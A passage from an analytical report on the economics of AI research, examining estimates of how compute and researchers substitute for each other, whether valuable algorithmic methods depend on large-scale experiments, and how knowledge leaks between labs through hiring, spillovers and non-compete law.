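Part of his case is that the estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while applying them to AI means extrapolating over several factors of ten. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers and the same machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but after some years the owners rearrange production around them. The Cobb–Douglas case, with ρ at 0, describes the economy well over the long run.

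These points also apply to a lab with more chips than its staff know how to use. It could reorganise its work, for instance by having programs search many possible architectures or by running all its experiments at a larger scale. Davidson mentions evolution as an extreme case, since it produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error with almost no thought.

His other arguments apply only to labour. The economic estimates cover firms that hired more workers, not firms whose workers became cleverer or thought faster, and he expects cleverness to matter a lot in research. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. A lab that only buys chips gets none of this benefit, so one could accept Davidson's optimism about AI researchers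 and still expect modest returns to compute alone.

A reader commenting on Davidson's essay objected to any σ well below 1. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and human labour by perhaps three or four. If chips and researchers were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra chips nearly useless. Labs should also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they aren't. Davidson found this a convincing argument against the simple form of the model, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

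But he thought another form might survive, in which research needs experiments close in size to the lab's largest training run. The compute for each of these experiments has grown along with the models, so a lab whose total compute and largest run both grow a hundredfold can run no more of them than before. On this view, the supply of experiments hasn't exploded and may even have shrunk.

Another reply in the same discussion was that the quantities alone aren't enough to determine σ. Compute has become far cheaper relative to wages, so firms would have bought more of it per employee under almost any σ. The relevant measure is how far the mix of compute and labor shifted for a given change in their relative price.

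### Four labs and 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu set out to measure that. A firm that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its mix of compute and staff according to this rule:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, research compute per employee should double when σ is 1, quadruple when σ is 2, and not change when σ is 0. So the slope of a line fitted to past data gives σ.

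The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. Some of the wage data come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, and most of the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. The compute figures use the rental price of the chips each firm was probably using.

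The fitted σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This would make chips and researchers very good substitutes.

Then they fitted the version with near-frontier experiments. It replaces K with E, the number of such experiments a lab can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for what researchers can learn from runs smaller than the full size. This adds training compute to the fitted equation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is well within the range of error around zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all.

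The two results conflict because the price of research falls in one version and rises in the other. A chip operation became far cheaper over the decade, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell. In both versions, labs spent a rising share of their money on compute. That means they were using compute to replace other inputs if it was getting cheaper, but apparently couldn't do without it if it was getting more expensive.

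### How much rests on one ratio

Whitfill and Wu had no real data on research compute for either version. They had estimates of the compute used to train each firm's published models, and one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They therefore assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute was also one to three at every lab in every year.

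If the true ratio was different but constant, the first estimate would be unaffected, because a constant factor shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. A ratio that drifted would bias the estimate. Because the price of labour relative to compute rose over the period, the true σ is above 2.58 if research took a growing share of compute and below 2.58 if that share shrank.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the second estimate. It makes E the same for every lab in every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect is in question. Research compute on the left side of the equation becomes training compute divided by three, and training compute is also on the right, so the two cancel out and only the number of employees is left to explain. The −0.10 means that among firms with the same training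 compute, those facing a 10% higher relative price of labour had about 1% more staff. That may be informative about how labs hire, but it is very indirect evidence on whether researchers can do without large experiments. The fit also looks better than it is, because the equation accounts for 98% of the variation partly by having training compute on both sides.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training changed a lot. The ratio itself is also uncertain, since Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024 would put research at more than nine times training rather than a third of it. The two figures may differ partly because of definitions, since a company can count a large run as training even if it never leads to a product.

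The checks in the paper's appendix weaken the first estimate further. σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67 when only the years from 2020 on are included, and 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10 when compute prices are calculated differently. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the first estimate is above it. The near-frontier estimate stays low across the checks, between −0.77 and 0.13, though every version relies on the same kind of data.

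Whitfill and Wu still give a reason to take the near-frontier version seriously. If raw compute were the right measure of the input, adding training compute to the equation should have left the estimate of σ roughly unchanged, but it didn't. The raw version, however, relies less on the invented ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

The gain a leading lab gets from more compute differs greatly between the two versions. In the raw version, a lab with 25 times the compute and the same staff is ten times as productive if λ is 1. In the near-frontier version, the gain depends on how the lab uses the compute. If it trains final models 25 times as large and divides its budget in the same proportions, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, and its research goes no faster.

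Davidson doubts the near-frontier version for two reasons. Researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the lab's compute. He also believes that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. One commenter replied that any one lab could have kept its number of experiments steady by raising its budget as models grew. For example, it could always spend half its training compute on 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the total.

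### Asking researchers

Another way to estimate these exponents is to ask researchers. In March 2024, Forethought gave five of them a scenario that amounted to having 900 times as much labour but only the compute they would otherwise have had. Forethought summarises their answers as progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

Their individual estimates were even further apart. One person thought three years' worth of progress would take two years, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Another thought 60 years' worth would take three, a speed-up of 20 times. They also disagreed about whether the advantage would last. One expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast, as would happen if the easy gains ran out. Two others expected larger speed-ups over the longer stretch than over the shorter one.

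The formula for F can turn these answers into values of σ. With equal weights and λ at 1, σ is 0.5 if 900 times the labour makes research twice as fast, and 0.93 if it makes research 20 times as fast. With ten times the compute and the same staff, such a lab would do research between 1.8 and 3 times as fast. These figures extrapolate far from five guesses. They also assume that the formula is symmetrical and that a mind running 30 times as fast is worth the same as 30 minds, which is doubtful because much of research consists of steps that must be done in sequence.

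The interviewees differed most about how far thought could replace compute. Asked how much a lab would gain by running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, one said 5% and another said tenfold. In effect, they disagree about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. Unlike most economists, they presumably had first-hand experience of a lab.

Forecasters have also guessed at β more directly, in online discussions. One guess is that a lab with the same people and a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. Since 5^0.43 is 2, that makes β about 0.43, and a lab with ten times the compute would work 2.7 times as fast. Another guess, about Anthropic, is that doubling its chips would raise its research output by 18% and doubling its researchers would raise it by 50%. The exponents would then be 0.24 for compute and 0.58 for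 labour. In this model they add up to λ, so λ would be 0.82. With a β of 0.24, a lab with ten times the compute would work only 1.7 times as fast.

Labs' budgets provide another way to estimate s, the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more compute. If a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on chips adds as much research as the last dollar it spends on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues show that s then equals compute's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for all the rest, s would be about 0.67 and β would be 0.67 × λ, which is about 0.33 if λ is 0.5 and 0.67 if λ is 1.

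This reasoning implies that compute has a larger effect on research than the guess about Anthropic does, and it probably overestimates that effect. Besides speeding up this year's research, labs may be stockpiling compute for later or taking it as part of a deal with an investor. They may also be short of researchers because they can't train new staff fast enough, however much they are willing to pay. In each case, the budget includes more compute than its effect on research would justify.

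### What the estimates leave tangled together

None of these figures comes from an experiment that gave a team more compute, held everything else fixed and measured how much faster the team worked. In the historical data, compute, staff, pay and model size all grew together. The return to research combines λ and φ, Whitfill and Wu's estimates concern only σ, and in the interviews, labour varied rather than compute. The direct figures for β are either guesses or depend on how sensibly labs spend their money.

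Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign researchers and experimental compute to teams. This would be expensive, so they propose AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. A lab could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both, which would be cheaper still.

Answers to those three questions would give rough values for the labour exponent, β and λ, but would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, λ at 1 and ρ at −0.4, doubling either input alone multiplies research speed by 1.38. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 1.91, while doubling both inputs together gives 2. The two figures would be equal in the Cobb–Douglas case. A manager's guess isn't accurate enough to detect a 5% difference, so finding σ would require much larger changes in the mix of chips and people.

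A trial at one lab also wouldn't show whether research needs more experimental compute as the final models grow, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. Answering that would require trials at several sizes of frontier model.

A lab that buys chips without hiring staff can now use some of them for experiments and some to run AI programmers, so its extra compute adds to both K and L. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI contributed no research labour because their data end in 2024.

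## Do the most valuable ideas need the largest experiments?

The near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that research depends on experiments close in size to a lab's largest models. This would make sense if the most valuable methods improved large models a lot but small ones only a little. A lab with plenty of compute could then find methods that its rivals lacked the compute to test, and extra chips would remain useful after the returns to small experiments had diminished.

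### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers express the value of a new training method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let this gain vary with the size of the training run. They write it as f(C), where a model trained with the new method using C/f(C) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method using C operations.

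An innovation is scale-independent if f(C) is the same at every C, so one test at any size is enough to measure its value. It is scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C, in which case a small test may miss most of its benefit.

The main example of a scale-dependent innovation is the Transformer, which replaced a type of recurrent network called the LSTM. Its attention mechanism compares every word of a text with every other. This is a heavy overhead for a small model, but the Transformer's parallel processing is an advantage in large training runs.

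Mixture-of-experts models are probably another example. A router in these models sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters without doing more computation per word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one paper that estimated a sevenfold gain over ordinary Transformers at 10^22 operations, and another that estimated a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but the gain rose with compute in both papers.

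### Tests on very small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for this pattern in two scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps on web text, adding one method at a time to a baseline model. They counted how many steps the modified model needed to match the baseline's final loss, its error in predicting the next word. If it needed 25,000 steps, the gain was 2. If the modified model never caught up, they took its best loss and checked how soon the baseline had reached it.

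| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Scale-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Scale-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Scale-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Scale-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Scale-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Scale-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

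Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode the order of the words. FlashAttention moves data around the chip more efficiently, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query attention saves memory, mostly when the finished model is serving users, and sparse attention skips many of the comparisons between words.

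The two methods in the last rows harmed the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But neither method's gain rose above 1, and the supposedly scale-independent gains shrank as the model grew, which by definition they shouldn't.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and the baseline only 3.54, so sparse attention must have matched the baseline within 50,000 steps, and its gain should be at least 1. If the losses are right, the method was harmful at the smaller size and helpful at the larger one, which would be better evidence of scale dependence than the reported gains.

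Even so, we can infer little about frontier models from a doubling in size. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, about 6,000 times as many as the larger test model. The experiments also didn't cover mixture-of-experts or the Transformer's replacement of earlier designs, so Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results for those. They estimated the Transformer's gain as a factor of 20 to 50 by comparing the training compute of translation systems in the 2017 paper that introduced it. But an estimate from one range of compute can't show how the gain changes with scale.

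Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, guessed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. He acknowledges that nearly all the scale-dependent methods his team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the figure depends on how one classifies a single invention.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested that invention directly. They were trying to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

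The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to measure how much it contributes. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, including a newer activation function (1.17) and rotary embeddings (1.44). Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting up text brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

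Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20 million and 29 million parameters respectively. In both families, loss fell with compute according to a power law:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below on that text, and a is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the compute used to train the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies that gain by about 2.4. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an α of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed the exponent.

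Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. At that size, the move from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives a factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, which divides compute better between model size and training data, gives a further factor of 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the same decade of progress may have given a factor of just 20.

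Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the main result extrapolates some five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues increased or decreased the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Better tuning might also close some of the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs.

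The 88% also leaves out most of labs' gains from better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes 3.7. They measured performance by question-answering tests rather than loss, and they warn that larger models may benefit less from careful data selection and more from improvements to the model.

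### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

A method can be most valuable at large scale and still take little compute to discover. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. The gain was already visible at that scale. Much of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues measured came later, as labs trained ever larger versions of the published design without needing any further discovery.

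Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. These figures cover only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. They leave out failed attempts and often later tests of whether the method still helps a large model, where a big lab's compute would matter most. The catalogue also can't include anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has kept secret.

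However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 operations and about a thousand H100s. Going by OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, a leading Chinese lab with 100 megawatts would have roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents. It could run experiments of that size, but a leader with 25 times as much compute could run 25 times as many.

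### Predicting large results from small experiments

Labs don't have to test every idea at full size. They can train several small models with the old method and several with the new one, fit a line to each set, and extend both lines to the size of the final model to see which is lower. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a similar process in an interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote. His researchers try many ideas at small scale, take the promising ones to medium scale, and test the survivors in larger experiments before adding them to the final recipe.

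Davidson's case against the near-frontier version, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, rests partly on such extrapolation. But extrapolation has failed badly at least once. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that implied most additional compute should go to bigger models and relatively little to more data. The Chinchilla study later found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute lost to this mistake. The factor is only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, which a lab working at that scale would hardly have noticed, but it is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40 at 10^25.

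Small models were only part of the problem. Kaplan's team also left some parameters out of its count and used the same warm-up period for runs of every length. More careful experiments at the same scale could have avoided both errors.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped small models but became counterproductive with enough compute. A lab that can't run the larger test risks building its final model around such a method. Other problems, such as unstable training, may not appear until a lab trains a large model.

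Josephson replied to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is tiny compared with a final training run but far more than most independent researchers can get. He thinks experiments of this size are often enough to reveal a scale-dependent method. If he is right, labs don't need constant near-frontier runs, but compute still gives them a research advantage.

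Davidson's historical argument, that progress hasn't slowed as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, also has a weakness. If much of the measured progress came from training larger Transformers, the statistics could have kept improving even while labs discovered fewer new methods. Steady progress would then not show that near-frontier experiments were dispensable. But larger training runs can't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely cause.

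On this evidence, labs probably need experiments big enough to show how a method's benefit changes with size, and that size is rising. They don't seem to need many experiments close to the size of the final model. The leader therefore has a real advantage in research, but a smaller one than the 88% figure might suggest.

### DeepSeek's efficient methods

DeepSeek has much less compute than the largest American labs, but it has found methods that other labs use. Its final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on full H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues judge to be no better than V3. Part of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense model rather than a mixture of experts, and neither figure includes the research that preceded the run.

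DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier words that a model keeps in memory. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, lists it among the more substantial architectural changes that big labs have recently adopted. DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimisation for reinforcement learning. This method scores several answers to the same question against one another, so the lab doesn't need to train a second model to estimate how good each answer should be.

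A lab that is short of compute has a strong reason to look for savings like these. In Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations in V3, though labs tend to cite their own work, which may inflate the number.

These examples show that labs other than the richest can make important discoveries. Scale may still matter, since Josephson counts DeepSeek's most valuable methods among those that work best at large scale, and DeepSeek had enough chips to train a very large model. Reinforcement learning may also require a starting model above some threshold of ability, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought cites suggestive but inconclusive evidence that small models improve much less from it. A lab could have a good enough starting model without being the leader.

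### What a leaked method is worth

The formula for effective compute, E = A × C, assumes that a follower can copy all of a leader's algorithmic efficiency (A). For a method whose benefit depends on scale, the efficiency a follower gains also depends on its own physical compute (C).

Suppose the leader trains its models with 25 times the follower's compute and discovers a method that gives it a hundredfold gain. While the method stays secret, the leader has 2,500 times the follower's effective compute. If the method leaks and is scale-independent, the follower gets the same hundredfold gain, and the ratio falls back to 25. If the gain instead grows with training compute C as C^0.39, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the follower gains a factor of only 29, and the ratio falls to about 87. The leak still removes most of the leader's advantage, but the remaining ratio is 3.5 times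 as large as it would be with a scale-independent method.

That remainder shrinks if the follower acquires more compute. According to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the follower's compute grew at that rate, it would match the leader's current level in a little over two years and the follower would get the full hundredfold gain, although the leader would by then have moved on to larger models.

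A scale-dependent method also becomes harder to keep secret as researchers get more compute, because its advantage is easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. A well-built Transformer might then be a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be a hundred times as efficient, which researchers would be unlikely to miss. But until a follower has enough compute to see such an advantage itself, a leak may be the only way it can learn that the method works at large scale.

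## What reaches rivals through departing researchers and public clues?

A researcher who moves to another lab brings knowledge that the previous employer paid for, and some of it can be explained in a sentence. For example, someone who has seen a method work at large scale can tell new colleagues to use it, which spares them much of the testing they would otherwise do before trusting it.

Knowing what failed can be as valuable as knowing what worked. Suppose a lab tries 20 changes to its training recipe, each at the same cost, and two of them help. A rival that hires someone who remembers those two can confirm them with two trials. If the new hire remembers only ten of the failures, the rival has ten changes to try instead of 20. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) notes that top researchers know the results of experiments that competitors haven't run and that would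 be very expensive to repeat. Labs seldom publish their failures, and a finished product reveals little about them, so rivals probably learn of them mainly through hiring.

A researcher also brings skill, especially in choosing experiments. In an example from the same essay, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring several very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. Some people are also good at "yolo runs", in which they make many changes at once and rely on intuition instead of testing each change separately. This skill should be especially useful to a follower that is short of compute.

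### What stays behind

When researchers leave a lab, its code, training data and model weights still belong to the lab. The chips also stay behind, along with much of the knowledge of how to keep them working together. In Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024), an interview with the podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, Wang thought that even a spy who stole a model's weights and read the lab's emails for months would lack the expertise gained by training on very large clusters. Some of that expertise may apply only to one installation, such as the data centre that Microsoft built for OpenAI. Fanelli said that a lab needs experts in systems engineering and hardware as well as algorithms, so a researcher with an original idea may be unable to use it without the rest of the team.

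Fanelli's two examples support different conclusions. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and at the time he thought their Claude models had matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The team behind the French lab Mistral came from Meta, where some of them had worked on Llama, and he judged Mistral's model better than Llama for its size. The interview predates Llama 3, and Anthropic has since become one of the leading labs. But the company has also acquired an enormous amount of compute, so we can't tell how much of its rise comes from what its founders already knew.

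Such knowledge also goes out of date. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Fanelli remarked that anyone who stole it two years later would already be two years behind. Recruits can at best bring a follower up to where their old employer was when they left, and that employer keeps advancing. A follower that hires steadily from the leader might stay a constant distance behind, while one that hires only once would fall further behind again unless its own research kept up.

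### How quickly technology leaked in other industries

Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a year of secrecy would leave the leader's algorithms three times as efficient as its rivals'. The advantage could last longer, because rivals who know how a product works may not yet be able to make it.

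Studies that follow citations find much slower diffusion. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers and found that science most commonly took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These delays probably overstate how long a rival stays ignorant, since its staff must learn of an idea, use it and publish the result before a citation appears.

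Some of this knowledge spreads when engineers change jobs. Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed citations to important semiconductor patents and found that knowledge stayed local in some regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They also tracked where the patent holders worked and showed that moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread within a region.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) made the best-known attempt to put a value on leakage, in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*. They separated two effects that a firm's research can have on other companies, which may learn from it but may also lose customers to the firm. They did this by comparing which technologies firms patented and which markets those firms sold to. Two firms may patent in the same fields but have no customers in common, or share customers but patent in different fields.

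The technological similarity of firms i and j is

similarity = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

where Tᵢ lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class. The result is 1 if the two firms divide their patents in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has all its patents in chip design and another has half in chip design and half in displays, their similarity is 0.71. The pool of outside research that a firm can learn from is the sum of every other firm's accumulated R&D, weighted by similarity.

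Bloom and his co-authors concluded that society's total return on R&D was at least twice that of the firm that paid for it. They tried to establish cause and effect by using changes in tax incentives, which lead some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to their field's prospects. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms, and put the return on an additional dollar of R&D at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm itself.

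The difference of 44.1 percentage points is spread over all the other firms, so any single rival receives far less. The figure also depends on the method used to separate cause from effect. When Lucking and colleagues relied on the tax changes, the link between outside research and a firm's market value shrank by two-thirds, possibly because good news for a field raises both its firms' value and their interest in research. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their R&D by 10%. It doubts that an effect this size could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

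Lucking and colleagues also found that when the pool of outside research was 10% larger, a firm's own R&D relative to its sales was 12.5% higher. Firms apparently respond to other people's discoveries by doing more research of their own, not by saving the money. MiniMax and Z.ai fit this pattern, since both still spend far more on experimental compute than on final training runs. If leaked ideas could replace most experiments, these two labs ought to be among the first to run fewer of them.

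None of these studies covers frontier AI labs, and most measure knowledge through patents or papers, which leave out much of what an AI lab learns.

### Non-compete clauses

A firm can try to keep its staff from taking knowledge to a rival with a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. According to Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, the usual term is one or two years, and nearly half the engineers in a survey said that an employer had asked them to sign one. A milder option, the non-disclosure agreement, lets people change jobs as long as they keep the old employer's secrets. But the old employer can't find out what they tell their new colleagues as easily as it can find out where they work.

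California doesn't enforce non-competes, because Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's rule encouraged people in Silicon Valley to move quickly between employers and to start-ups, while Massachusetts law discouraged such moves in Route 128, the technology district around Boston.

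Two regions differ in many ways besides their employment law, so this comparison can't show what non-competes do by themselves. Michigan accidentally provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature repealed several antitrust laws, one of which contained a little-noticed ban on non-competes. Lawyers soon noticed that firms could now enforce them. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) treated the change as a natural experiment, using patents to see when inventors changed employers. They compared people who had already patented in Michigan with similar inventors in ten states that continued to restrict non-competes.

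Michigan's inventors became less likely to change jobs, relative to the others. In an early draft of the study, the drop was about 20% for inventors outside the car industry, and larger for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A specialist's best alternative employers tend to be direct competitors, which a non-compete rules out. AI researchers are in the same position, so California's rule probably matters more for them than for most engineers.

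Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, used the same accident to study moves between states. Non-competes drove inventors from states that enforced them to states that didn't, and the effect was strongest for people whose work had the most impact. So a lab that moved to a stricter state to protect its secrets might have trouble keeping its best researchers.

The effect on innovation as a whole is less obvious, because a firm that can keep its staff has more reason to invest in research but learns less from others. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) used changes in state law to show that stricter enforcement led firms to spend more on R&D but produce fewer patents. The evidence suggested that knowledge spread less because inventors moved less. A leading AI lab might still prefer strict enforcement,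 because its lead over rivals could grow even if everyone's research slowed.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts have accepted limited non-competes since a case in 1711. A delay could be quite effective in AI, because a researcher who has to wait a year before joining a competitor arrives with methods that are a year old. But a rich competitor may be able to pay for the researcher's release. Marx and Fleming mention that Nortel, a telecoms company, once paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive from his non-compete. Epoch AI thinks a star AI researcher earns more than that in a year.

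An employer that can't stop its staff from joining a rival can still sue over trade secrets. Apple has sued OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. These are one party's accusations, but they describe a kind of leak that non-competes wouldn't prevent, because a candidate can reveal information in an interview without changing jobs.

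### Moves between AI labs

Google lost two researchers to rivals in one month in 2026, Axios reported. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta.

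All of these people went to companies with a lot of compute. Shazeer and Jumper moved between labs whose compute was within a factor of 1.5, by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Such moves can even out knowledge among the leading labs, but they don't directly help a lab with a twenty-fifth of the compute. Weng and the Safe Superintelligence executive left much smaller companies for larger ones. Top researchers told Axios that access to compute was among the things they cared about most, along with influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach.

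Sutskever and Weng had both earlier left OpenAI for start-ups, though, so knowledge also travelled in the other direction. Headlines about famous people are also a poor sample, because the news rarely covers moves by less famous engineers. Those engineers may matter more for leakage, since a lab needs many of them to make an idea work.

Pay suggests how much the labs want these people. Epoch AI roughly estimates that superstar researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at the same labs. Meta allegedly offered some OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so a recruit who saved 2% of that in one year would be worth $100 million.

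An offer of $100 million may be mostly for a researcher's future work, with little of it for what they learned at their previous lab. We therefore can't infer from such offers that one researcher knows $100 million worth of secrets. Epoch AI's main explanation for the high pay is the "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and only a few models serve them all, so a slight improvement by one researcher can reach every user. If several ordinary researchers can't produce the same improvement together, a lab will pay a lot for someone only slightly better. Many of the stars also manage teams.

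Frequent moves also hurt employers. Axios notes that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. A lab that gains an insight by hiring and then loses part of a team to another lab may not benefit overall.

### Meta's recruits

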